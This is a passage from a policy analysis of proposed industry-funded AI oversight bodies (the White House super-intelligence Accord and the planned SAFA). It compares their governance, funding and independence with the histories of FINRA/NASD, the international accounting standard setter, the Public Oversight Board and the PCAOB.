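The developers have made a separate set of promises with nearer deadlines. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

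The Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It asks each company for four layers of checks, which another law firm sets out in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026):

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack into other systems
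- an internal team that verifies that these controls work and fixes problems
- outside auditors who assess the controls independently
- an independent committee of the company's own board, which reviews the audit reports and enforces repairs

The companies joined voluntarily, and there is no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and set dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement that CNA carried. By the same date, the companies are to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

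All of these duties fall on the companies separately. Each hires its own auditor, runs its own internal team and answers to a committee of its own directors. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and to establish safety standards, and those meetings could lead to something more permanent. But the Accord doesn't create a shared organisation with a board, a budget or staff, so the companies have no joint body to cede control of.

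The separate structure helps explain how Meta and Nvidia could sign. It matches Zuckerberg's view that companies should answer for their own products, and it gives no company power over its rivals. Each company also controls its own examination. It chooses the auditor, and Baker Botts mentions no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

One of SAFA's planned functions is to decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, but six companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, when SAFA may not yet exist. The first auditors will probably start work without a common standard for their qualifications. SAFA might later have to tell its founders that an auditor they had chosen did not meet its requirements.

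The day after the White House meeting, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI to executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace. Hassabis is the principles' most prominent backer in the technology industry. The principles call on AI developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms. They do not create a joint body, and The National reports that they are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

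### Which powers have an owner

Neither Hassabis's essay nor the September reports say who would hold most of the eight powers.

| Power | Hassabis's proposal, July | Reports on SAFA, September |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | Some seats for independent experts and open-source representatives; no word on who fills them | Working group is discussing a chair; no rule for directors |
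| Hiring the chief executive | No details | Working group is looking for the first one; no rule for successors |
| Setting the budget | Mostly industry money; no formula | No details |
| Choosing what to examine | The body, at first in consultation with the companies | The body sets standards and decides which models need assessment; in-house testing undecided |
| Granting access to models | The companies, until testing becomes compulsory | No details |
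| Approving publication | No details | Rules for incident reports; no word on test findings |
| Amending the charter | No details | No details |
| Leaving or dissolving the body | Companies may stay out during the voluntary stage; no word on dissolution | No details |

Both versions give the body itself most of the say over what it examines. SAFA would therefore be independent in this respect only if the companies did not control its board. For now, the companies' working group can hire the chief executive, but only because nobody else is able to.

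The order in which the companies settle these questions could affect the outcome. Before accepting the job, a chief executive hired before the companies write the charter can demand protection from dismissal and control over publication. One hired later will have to work with whatever powers the companies have kept for themselves.

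## FINRA: an industry-funded regulator under government supervision

FINRA, the model for both Hassabis's proposal and SAFA, is a private Delaware corporation. It writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms and runs the exams brokers must pass, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling (Just Yet)*. The firms fund FINRA but hold a minority of its board seats. Until 1996 they held a majority on the board of its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). They gave up that majority during a federal investigation.

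### A regulator run by dealers

Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938 to regulate the over-the-counter market, in which dealers trade shares directly with one another instead of on an exchange. The NASD was founded the following year. In a report on the NASD's later failures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1996) still saw advantages in self-regulation. It said that people in the industry understand the market and can respond quickly to problems, that they can enforce ethical standards that go beyond the law, and that they save the government from building a large bureaucracy.

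The SEC oversaw the NASD from the start, and the law required the NASD's rules to protect investors. But member firms always had a majority on its board, although investors and companies that issued shares also had some seats. Committees of members did much of the daily work. In each district, a committee elected by local firms decided whether to bring disciplinary cases, judged those cases, and decided which new firms could join.

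The NASD also owned the Nasdaq stock market, which opened in 1971. Nasdaq relied on market makers, firms that offer to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, is a cost to investors. Prices could move in eighths of a dollar, but for many stocks the market makers quoted only even eighths, such as $20 1/4 or $20 1/2 and never $20 3/8. This kept the spread at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would have lost at least $250 instead of $125.

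Market makers who narrowed the spread sometimes got phone calls complaining about it, or found that others would not trade with them. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the firms, so custom and some intimidation were apparently enough to keep spreads wide.

### Almost six years from warning to reform

The NASD's Trading Committee, made up largely of market makers, discussed the custom on 27 June 1990. One member called it an "ethic". The committee concluded that the custom was an internal matter for a traders' association. Staff from the NASD's legal and market surveillance departments attended the meeting, but the NASD did not investigate.

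Two years later, a senior NASD executive wrote a memo about the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure on dealers who narrowed their spreads. He recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. Top managers received the memo but again opened no investigation. When *Forbes* reported in 1993 on the complaining phone calls, the same executive told the top managers he believed that part of the story.

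The NASD therefore knew enough to act. Of the eight powers, choosing what to examine mattered most here. The dealers had no findings against themselves to suppress, because the NASD had not started an inquiry that could produce any.

The NASD also guarded against unfavorable results in research it paid for. The SEC found that the NASD sometimes ran a preliminary study to see the likely results before hiring an outside economist. One contract let the NASD prevent publication by paying $1,000, and an internal memo explained that poor results might bring bad publicity.

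Outsiders eventually forced the NASD to change its governance. In May 1994 the press reported on a study by two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, which suggested that market makers were tacitly colluding. The NASD denied this and tried to discredit the study with its own research. Class actions against market makers followed that summer, and the SEC opened a formal inquiry in the autumn. In November the NASD's board appointed a committee under Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review its governance. The committee reported in September 1995, and dealers lost their majority on the board in April 1996.

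That was almost six years after the Trading Committee's discussion, but only about 18 months after the SEC opened its inquiry. The NASD adopted most of Rudman's recommendations before the SEC ordered anything, so the change was formally voluntary. Given how the dealers had responded to the earlier warnings, they were very unlikely to have made it without the investigation. At the same pace, a joint AI body that ignored its first warning in 2027 would get a new board in about 2033.

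### Government pressure and public seats

The NASD's enforcement record suggests that government pressure had an effect before the public majority arrived. During most of 1994, market makers and other dealers reported at least 3.6 per cent of Nasdaq trades late, against 0.09 per cent on the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC counted the cases that the NASD brought against firms belonging to both markets, which included the largest:

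| Year | Refusing to trade at the displayed price | Reporting trades late or wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2 | 9 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 |
| 1993 | 0 | 4 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 |
| 1995 | 13 | 16 |

The dealers still held their majority throughout 1995. The SEC attributed the jump to the NASD having learned of the SEC's concerns. The numbers are small, and the effort might have faded once the investigators left, but the jump is some evidence that credible government supervision can change a body's behaviour even while the industry controls its board.

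The SEC was slow to step in, however. A 1963 study of the securities markets had already described dealers who failed to honour their prices and who cooperated when they should have been competing. Until Congress changed the law in 1975, the SEC could do little to a failing self-regulatory organisation except end its registration or impose rules on it, and it rarely acted. An agency will be reluctant to use its main sanction if that means closing a body down. After 1975 the SEC could also censure a body and order specific reforms, as it did with the NASD.

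Under the settlement in the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Proceedings, Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions* (1996), the NASD had twelve months to give public and other non-industry members at least half the seats on its board and main committees, including the one that nominated directors. Its regulatory staff gained sole discretion over what to investigate and prosecute, and district committees no longer had a say in whether to bring cases or whom to admit. The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement, and in return the SEC did not seek a fine. An independent consultant was to report on progress until August 1999.

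The change in admissions is relevant to the fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry. In New York, a committee made up largely of people from market-making firms had encouraged close scrutiny of applicants who planned to use an automated small-order system that market makers disliked. Some applications took much longer as a result, and the NASD imposed conditions on new members that its own rules did not allow. Established AI developers who wrote the tests for newcomers would have a similar opportunity to obstruct them.

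### Who governs FINRA

In 2007 the NASD took over some of the New York Stock Exchange's work of regulating brokerages, and the combined organisation became FINRA. Each side wanted protection from the other, so for the first three years FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* allowed a governor (FINRA's term for a director) to be removed only by governors from the same side. This protection then expired without a vote. Founders of an AI body could likewise set their reserved powers to expire automatically after a fixed period.

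FINRA's board must have 16 to 25 governors, and public governors must outnumber industry governors. The SEC (2008) listed ten industry seats. Firms with at least 500 registered staff elect three governors, firms with no more than 150 elect another three, and those in between elect one. The board appoints the other three from particular parts of the industry, such as investment companies. FINRA's chief executive also has a seat but counts as neither public nor industry.

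The board had 24 members in 2026, according to FINRA's *Governance* page. If that figure includes the chief executive and every industry seat is filled, there are 13 public governors, just enough to pass a motion on their own. The by-laws do not guarantee them a majority. On a full board of 11 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive, the public governors would be one vote short of the 12 needed to pass a motion.

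The balance of votes also depends on who attends. A quorum is a majority of the board, including at least half the public governors, so a board with 13 public governors needs seven of them. If only those seven attended, along with the chief executive and all ten industry governors, the industry governors would have ten of the 18 votes and could pass a motion by themselves. The public governors can prevent this if more of them attend, or if enough of them stay away to deny a quorum.

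A nominating committee proposes candidates for every seat except the chief executive's. Its members are governors, and it must have at least as many public governors as industry governors. Member firms vote only for the seven elected industry governors, and a candidate the committee passed over can get on the ballot with signatures from 3 per cent of the eligible firms. The whole board appoints the public governors, so the industry governors have a vote on who they are. These governors serve three-year terms, with no more than two in a row. Removing one takes two thirds of the board, or 16 votes out of 24, which neither the public nor the industry governors have on their own.

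Brokerages have therefore ceded most of the eight powers. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, and the firms cannot choose or remove the public governors directly. But the firms have kept some influence over the charter, since the board must submit changes in the by-laws to them. The SEC also has influence over the charter, and approved the 2007 by-laws in an order of 26 July that year (cited in SEC 2011).

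### Why a brokerage cannot walk away

In the earlier example, the AI developer facing a delayed launch could withhold its money or its model, or leave. Under FINRA's by-laws, a brokerage has none of these options.

FINRA estimates its costs each year and sets fees to cover them, divided equitably among members and others who use its systems. This works much like a levy, although the board has more discretion than it would under a fixed formula. A firm cannot reduce its payment because it is unhappy with an investigation. If a firm falls behind on its fees, FINRA can suspend or cancel its membership after 15 days' notice. FINRA can also suspend a firm that refuses to hand over required information, after offering it a hearing. An AI body with the same power could suspend a developer for withholding a model.

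Brokerages may resign at any time, but a resignation does not normally take effect until the firm has paid its debts and FINRA has finished any case against it. Even then, FINRA has two years to bring a new case over the firm's earlier conduct. Brokerages also have few alternatives to FINRA membership. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that expulsion effectively bars a firm from the US securities markets.

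The three main parts of the model solve different problems. Public governors dilute the industry's votes. Compulsory membership stops firms from threatening to leave. The SEC is the backstop if the board is still too lenient. It must approve FINRA's rules, firms can appeal disciplinary decisions to it, and it can sanction FINRA itself. In 1990 the NASD had SEC oversight but no public majority on its board, and it ignored its members' misconduct for years.

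A voluntary AI body would have the opposite weakness. It would begin with at most the independent directors, who could not stop a company from leaving over a damaging finding. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) suggests that contracts could partly substitute for a mandate by committing developers to provide money and model access together for several years, so that neither could be "quietly withdrawn". But a contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and they could decline to renew.

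FINRA also oversees many more firms than a jointly funded AI safety body would. In 1995, 512 firms were registered to make markets on Nasdaq, and many other brokerages had no stake in wide spreads. Even so, the best-organised group got its way. A body run by three AI developers would have hardly any disinterested board members unless it recruited them from outside the industry.

### How well FINRA polices brokers

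Public governors have had to outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board since it began in 2007, but critics still think the regulator is too lenient. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, who said that fines were too low and that some larger brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Whistleblowers have also accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms.

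FINRA has also been slow to use its new power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. It labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label, based on public records of complaints, regulatory actions and ties to expelled firms. SLCG may have an interest in finding misconduct because it advises firms involved in securities litigation, and FINRA could have had information that the public records lacked, but it is still surprising that FINRA labelled no firms.

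This evidence suggests that public seats, compulsory membership and a backstop are not enough to make an industry-funded regulator strict, though it doesn't show that FINRA does worse than a government agency would.

One possible reason is who fills the public seats. The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, found that many public governors had joined the board after long careers in the securities industry. Some were academics or former regulators, but few were known mainly as investor advocates. InvestmentNews' *Finra needs to get serious about its pledge to protect investors* (2017) noted that the complaint was not new. Nguyen and colleagues call the problem "composition drift" and list it among the open questions for an AI regulator.

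Under the by-laws, public seats could increasingly go to people from the industry. Someone who worked for a brokerage stops counting as an industry governor one year after leaving, and can then take a public seat if no material business relationship remains. The board that makes the appointment includes ten industry governors, who may prefer a former colleague to a stranger and are unlikely to favor a lawyer who sues brokerages.

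PIABA's members would naturally like more people like themselves on the board, and a governor's career is weak evidence of how that governor votes. A retired broker may also spot a misleading answer more readily than a professor would. The trade-off between independence and expertise would be harder for an AI body, because few experts on frontier models have no ties to the developers. A gap longer than one year would help, but it would also exclude some people with the most recent knowledge.

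### The constitutional challenge

FINRA's legal position is less secure than its long history suggests. FINRA has accused the brokerage Alpine Securities of stealing more than $54.5 million from customers, according to A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA’s Enforcement Powers*. Alpine and an affiliated firm sued in October 2022, arguing that FINRA's structure and its power to expel members were unconstitutional.

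The case concerns FINRA's use of government power as a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body without adequate government supervision. Alpine also argued that people who use such power must be appointed like federal officers and answer to the president. FINRA's board chooses FINRA's officials, which protects them from politics but makes this second argument possible.

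In November 2024 a federal appeals court gave Alpine a narrow win. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) reports that all three judges agreed to bar FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The majority did not decide whether FINRA's officials needed a different kind of appointment. Judge Walker would have gone further. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* describes his view that FINRA exercises executive power when it investigates and prosecutes a case and makes the first ruling on it.

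The Supreme Court declined to take Alpine's case in 2025. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the whole complaint. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She said the eighth, a claim to a jury trial, belonged in a federal appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine said it would appeal.

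Other challenges to FINRA have continued. Bantz (2026), in *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*, reported that a different appeals court declined in July to rehear a case that the entrepreneur Mark Cuban had supported. Corso (2026), in *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, reported that a broker whom FINRA had penalised asked the Supreme Court in October to hear his case. FINRA's structure is intact for now, but FINRA must wait for SEC review before an expulsion takes effect.

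A purely voluntary AI body would be hard to challenge on these grounds because it would have no government power. If the law made passing its tests a condition of selling models in the United States, a developer that failed could make Alpine's arguments, and they would be stronger against a body that no agency supervised. The 2024 ruling suggests that the government would at least have to review a decision to shut a company out of the market before the decision took effect. Leaving out federal supervision may make SAFA easier to launch, but it would make the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan harder to defend in court.

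The review would also have to be fast. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker whom FINRA sanctioned after a four-year process. He waited another four years for the SEC to decide his appeal, and two more while FINRA and the SEC reconsidered part of the case. The Alliance is an advocacy group that wants the courts to end FINRA's enforcement powers, so it has probably picked an especially bad case. But even a one-year review would be little use to a developer waiting to release a model.

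## Accounting and auditing: one board released, one replaced by law

The accounting profession has given up more control than brokerages, which still elect some of FINRA's governors. In 2001, professional bodies handed the writing of international accounting standards to a board under independent trustees, because the SEC would not otherwise recognise the standards. In 2002, Congress replaced the board that US audit firms paid to oversee them. The firms had earlier withheld money for one of that board's investigations.

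The two bodies did different jobs. A standard setter writes the rules companies follow when they report their profits and debts. It needs experts and public consultation, but does not need access to confidential files. An audit regulator inspects the accounting firms that check those reports, so it needs access to the firms' working papers and some power to punish the firms. SAFA might do either job, but the companies would find it much harder to give up control of a body that tested their models.

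### How the standard setter left its founders

Professional accounting bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in London in 1973. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) says the committee was a club for its first 25 years. He wants AI developers to copy the design that replaced it.

The founders controlled the committee, but it could not make any company use its standards. It needed governments and securities regulators, above all the SEC, to do that. The SEC refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed. The founders could therefore keep control of a body with limited influence, or give up control and see the body's rules become law in many countries.

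The professional accountancy bodies gave up control of international standard-setting in 2001, when the International Accounting Standards Board took over the work. Under the new constitution, the trustees of a foundation appoint the board's members, raise its money and oversee its procedures, while the board decides what the standards say.

The rules on outside ties were strict. Gadinis reports that board members gave up their affiliations with accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Most worked full-time. A secondee who will soon return to an audit firm has to consider what that firm thinks of a new standard. The new rules removed that worry, but members could still hope for a job at a firm later.

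Funding changed less. The foundation could not tax anyone, so at first it relied on voluntary contributions, including some from the large audit firms. A donor that disliked a standard could stop giving, but it could not dismiss the people who wrote it. Funding was still an issue in April 2009, when staff told a meeting that the foundation would need to grow from 110 employees to 140 by 2013, with a budget of about £23 million. The regulators there offered little beyond general support for the trustees' approach to funding, according to IAS Plus' *Notes from the IASCF Monitoring Board meeting*.

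The founders got much of what they wanted in exchange. The European Union made the standards compulsory for its listed companies in 2005, according to the encyclopedia entry *IFRS Foundation*, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require them. The United States has kept its own standard setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB).

The trustees chose their own successors, which made the board independent of its funders but left nobody outside the foundation able to correct it. CFO's *SEC, Others to Oversee Global Accounting* (2009) noted that the board had more autonomy than FASB, because no agency supervised it the way the SEC supervises FASB.

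### The fair-value change of October 2008

The financial crisis showed that a board with no official supervisor could still be vulnerable to governments. The board's rules required banks to report many of their investments at fair value, roughly the price they would fetch in the market that day. Fair value shows investors what a bank could get if it had to sell. But when trading nearly stops, prices can fall far below what the bank expects to collect by holding the investments, and the bank has to report the difference as a loss.

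By October 2008 European politicians wanted relief for their banks. That month the board skipped its usual public consultation and changed its rules to let banks reclassify some assets so that they no longer had to report them at fair value.

The change had some justification, since American banks could already reclassify some assets in rare circumstances and European banks could fairly complain of a disadvantage. But a board that had reached this view on its own would normally have published a draft and waited for comments. The speed of the decision is the best evidence that politics drove it.

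The European Union could put pressure on the board without any donor threatening to withhold money. It could rewrite the standard for its own companies or stop using the board's standards altogether, and either step would have damaged the board's claim to be writing rules for the world. The board had gained its influence by persuading governments to adopt its standards, so it needed them to keep using those standards.

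An AI standards body could face the same problem. Suppose SAFA's independent directors set a strict test, Congress makes passing it a condition of sale, and a popular model then fails. Even if the developers had no votes on the board, they could ask the White House to press for an easier test.

### What the Monitoring Board can and cannot do

In January 2009 the foundation got an official overseer, the Monitoring Board. It was meant to provide a formal link between the trustees and public authorities, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Monitoring Board*. The founding members were the European Commission, Japan's Financial Services Agency, the SEC and the leaders of two committees of securities regulators. The Basel Committee, which coordinates banking supervisors, sent an observer. China's finance ministry and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority have since joined, according to IOSCO's *Monitoring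 Board of the International Financial Reporting Standards Foundation*.

Gadinis writes that this body took a veto over who sits on the standards board "and nothing else". The charter is different. In the version from Japan FSA (2013), the Monitoring Board's main duties include these:

- taking part in the nomination of trustees and approving the nominees
- giving its views on the choice of the standards board's chair
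- reviewing whether the trustees' funding arrangements are adequate
- reviewing how the trustees oversee the setting of standards, especially its procedures

The public authorities can therefore veto trustees, but they can only comment on the standards board's chair, whom the trustees appoint. They also cannot install trustees of their own. Under the 2009 memorandum quoted in the IFRS Foundation's *Cover note*, the trustees invite applications and run the selection, using procedures that the Monitoring Board has agreed to.

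A government that wanted to change a standard through this channel would have to block nominees until it got trustees it liked, then wait for those trustees to appoint different board members. That would take years, since only six trustees' terms ended in 2009, for example. A member also could not easily do this alone, because the others would have to agree.

This arrangement is a useful way to make a standard setter accountable without letting anyone dictate its standards. It offers much less protection against the kind of pressure European politicians applied in 2008. The European Commission, a member of the Monitoring Board, can still take its objections straight to the standards board, and the European Union can still refuse a standard. Formal oversight gives governments a slower, more respectable way to raise objections, but they do not have to use it in an emergency.

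### The auditors' own watchdog

The Public Oversight Board began as an alternative to legislation. In the 1970s several large American companies went bankrupt and others admitted to bribing foreign officials, and Congress questioned the work of their auditors. In 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national association, responded with a system of self-regulation. Firms that audited public companies would join a new section of the Institute and review one another's work every three years. The Public Oversight Board would watch over the section on the public's behalf.

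On paper the board had more independence than most joint bodies. Its five members came from outside the profession's leadership. According to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), it appointed its own members, chair and staff, set its own budget and wrote its own operating procedures. About 1,200 firms, which audited some 17,000 public companies, paid for it through their dues.

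Two people had doubts from the start. John Burton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told Congress in 1978 that people would probably see the firms' reviews of one another as "mutual back scratching". Harold Williams, then the SEC's chair, warned that the board would be effective only if nobody impeded its work. Charles Bowsher, the board's last chair, recalled both warnings in Senate testimony in March 2002. He thought the early reviews had led to real improvements in the firms' quality controls, but concluded that events had proved Burton and Williams right.

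Reviewers did not examine audits that were under investigation or in litigation, which were the ones most likely to have gone wrong. A separate committee looked into alleged audit failures, but it normally had no access to the firm's working papers or to the staff who had done the audit, and it could not compel anyone to testify. As a result, the system's inspectors missed most of the evidence about the worst cases. The limits on the committee existed because no law protected the confidentiality of what it learned, so an injured investor's lawyers might have obtained it.

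### The unpaid reviews of 2000

In late 1999 the SEC asked the Public Oversight Board to check whether the largest firms were following the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. An auditor who owns shares in a client, for instance, has a reason to overlook its problems. The SEC made the request after finding violations at PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the five largest firms.

The board's representatives presented a work plan for special reviews of the eight largest firms. On 3 May 2000 the director of the firms' section of the Institute replied that the section would not pay any invoice containing charges for the reviews until it and the board had determined that the reviews would take place and all parties had agreed on the work plan (Brumbeloe 2000). The section also put off Bowsher's request for a member firm to volunteer to help revise the plan.

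Bowsher told the Senate that the section had cut off funding to restrict the board's activities. The Journal of Accountancy, a magazine for the profession, reported that the section would stop paying until it, the board and the SEC had agreed on the scope and nature of the review. The letter's wording fits the Journal's milder account, because it made payment conditional on agreement. But the firms could then stop the reviews indefinitely by not agreeing, and a company should not be able to decide whether it is investigated.

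In June 2000 the five biggest firms and the SEC agreed that the board should conduct more limited reviews. The board later described "a singular lack of progress" over the following 21 months, and it never managed to carry out the reviews.

The firms could do all of this without a seat on the board or a vote on its members, staff or agenda, because they controlled its money. They had let the board set its own budget but had given it no means of collecting the funds.

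### A budget with a ceiling

In August 2000 the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, a group of experts the board had set up at the SEC's request, recommended that the board alone should decide its budget and that the profession should have to pay for it. The panel called this "no-strings-attached" funding and thought it essential.

The board got a formal charter in February 2001, after more than a year of negotiation. The charter capped the board's annual budget at $5.2 million. According to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's investigative agency, the board said the idea of a cap came from the Institute and one or more of the five biggest firms. The SEC's chief accountant at the time said the SEC's chair accepted the cap to get the firms to sign a charter at all.

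The cap left ample room for ordinary work. It was over 50 per cent higher than the board's recurring budget, which must therefore have been below about $3.5 million. But in fiscal 2000, when the board also paid for special studies, its total budget was within about $700,000 of the new ceiling. The cap would therefore have constrained mainly unusual investigations, which the firms had resisted. The board could get more money only if both the firms' committee and the Institute agreed.

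The board told the GAO that the cap should not have stopped it from operating. The board and the panel both expected the firms to pay to avoid the embarrassment of a public dispute over funding. That expectation was odd, because the firms had already withheld money openly in May 2000.

The Institute also refused to let the board approve appointments to the committee that wrote auditing standards or the one that ran the firms' section, and agreed only to consult the board on them. Institute officials argued that decisions about staff belonged to management, and that a board involved in them would be overseeing its own choices. That argument is fair for day-to-day hiring but less convincing for the people who set the profession's rules.

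### How the board ended itself

The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms. On 17 January 2002 the SEC's new chair, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a different oversight body, with private funding and a majority of public members. The SEC had discussed the plan with the Institute and the big firms. The Public Oversight Board had asked to join those discussions but was not admitted.

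Three days later its members voted to disband. They thought they could no longer oversee the profession and that appearing to do so would mislead the public. Bowsher compared the decision to an auditor resigning from a client. Pitt asked them to reconsider, according to Accountancy Age's *Audit board resigns amid rules shakeup* (2002), and said his plan would have strengthened their successor's independence. The board closed on 1 May.

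Most bodies in its position would have carried on. Its members were mainly retired officials and executives who had standing outside the board and did not need the work, which probably made it easier to leave. Even Bowsher, who had been a partner at Arthur Andersen for ten years, voted to leave.

The board's strongest sanction was to resign, which it could do only once. The resignation worked partly because Congress was already paying attention to Enron. If the members had resigned in May 2000, far fewer people would have noticed.

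There was also a gap in oversight. The SEC had the old board's executive director lead a transition staff, but the new regulator did not have a board until 25 October 2002, almost six months after the old board closed. If the firms had arranged the handover earlier, the two bodies could have overlapped.

### Fees that auditors cannot withhold

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects audit firms, writes auditing standards and punishes violations. Like FINRA, it is a private nonprofit corporation under SEC supervision. The SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget and the fee that funds it every year (Federal Register, 2006).

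Congress took up the departing board's main piece of advice, which was to put funding "beyond the reach of the profession". Most of the PCAOB's money comes from the public companies whose accounts the auditors check. The U.S. Code sets each company's share by a formula:

company's fee = total fee × (its average market value ÷ the average market value of all the companies that pay)

In 2026 public companies owe $280.3 million in total. If they were all in a single class, a company with 1 per cent of their combined market value would pay about $2.8 million. It could not reduce this amount by complaining about an inspection. An audit firm has even less leverage, because it pays only registration and annual fees.

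The number of payers also matters. More than 8,400 public companies pay the accounting fee, according to the Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB*. The average is roughly $33,000 each. No single company could pressure the regulator by threatening not to pay, but each of SAFA's three founders might, even under a formula. A levy on the many businesses that buy access to frontier models would be closer to the accounting fee, but only a legislature could impose it.

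Congress also required that the fines the PCAOB collects go to scholarships for accounting students, so the board has no financial reason to punish more firms.

The same law replaced FASB's voluntary contributions with a compulsory fee. FASB had no scandal comparable to the unpaid reviews, but its donors included companies that had to follow its rules. The law now gives it "an independent, stable source of funding", in the words of the U.S. Code. The SEC must approve the PCAOB's budget, whereas it reviews FASB's fee but is not required to approve FASB's budget. This lighter supervision suits a body that writes standards and does not investigate anyone.

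### Whether inspections made audits better

It is hard to tell whether PCAOB inspections improved audits by comparing those from before and after 2002, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed many other rules at the same time. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found a better comparison among foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB was supposed to inspect their auditors too, but some governments would not let its inspectors in.

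Auditors that the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Countries that admitted the inspectors may have differed in other ways from those that did not, which could explain some of the gap.

*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, 2011) examines the more than 600 audit firms, each with fewer than 100 public clients, that stopped auditing public companies after the Act. These firms had worse records on average than those that stayed. Their former clients' next auditors were more likely to warn that the client might not survive, which suggests that the departing firms had been too lenient.

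Both studies suggest that compulsory inspection raised the quality of audits, partly by driving out weak firms. Neither can show how much the inspectors' independence contributed, because other things changed at the same time. The Public Oversight Board's system had reviews but no subpoena power, while the PCAOB arrived with government backing, secure funding and full-time inspectors. An AI body that copied only the PCAOB's governance might get much smaller benefits. The exits also left small companies with fewer auditors to choose from, and tests that drove small AI developers out of the market would raise the same worry.

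### The audit regulator in 2026

The PCAOB's independence from audit firms has not protected it from the SEC. A divided SEC appointed its first board, and people alleged that the SEC's chair had withheld relevant information about the suitability of the board's new chairman from his fellow commissioners, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002).

Congress meant to make PCAOB members hard to remove. The U.S. Code lists three grounds for removal: wilfully breaking the law or the board's rules, wilfully abusing the position, and failing without good reason to enforce the rules. In 2010 the Supreme Court held in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* that this gave the members too much protection from the president, and the SEC can now dismiss them at will.

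The SEC has since used that power to remove four of the five members and appoint Demetrios Logothetis as chair, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. He took over in January 2026 after four decades at Ernst & Young, one of the four biggest audit firms, according to Dnews' *U.S. Audit Regulator Jim Logothetis Heads to Athens* (2026).

The departing Public Oversight Board had recommended that only a two-thirds vote of the members' own board could remove them. The heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury would have shared the power to appoint them. The SEC could not have replaced the leadership alone under that design, but the Supreme Court might well have struck it down too.

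The budget has also shrunk:

| Year | PCAOB budget | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $399.7 million | |
| 2026 | $362.1 million | −9.4 per cent |
| 2027, awaiting SEC approval in late November 2026 | $350 million | −3.3 per cent |

The 2026 budget cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' by 42 per cent, which still left them with more than $300,000 each, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The staff was due to fall from 864 to 817. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026), SEC chair Paul Atkins called the budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission".

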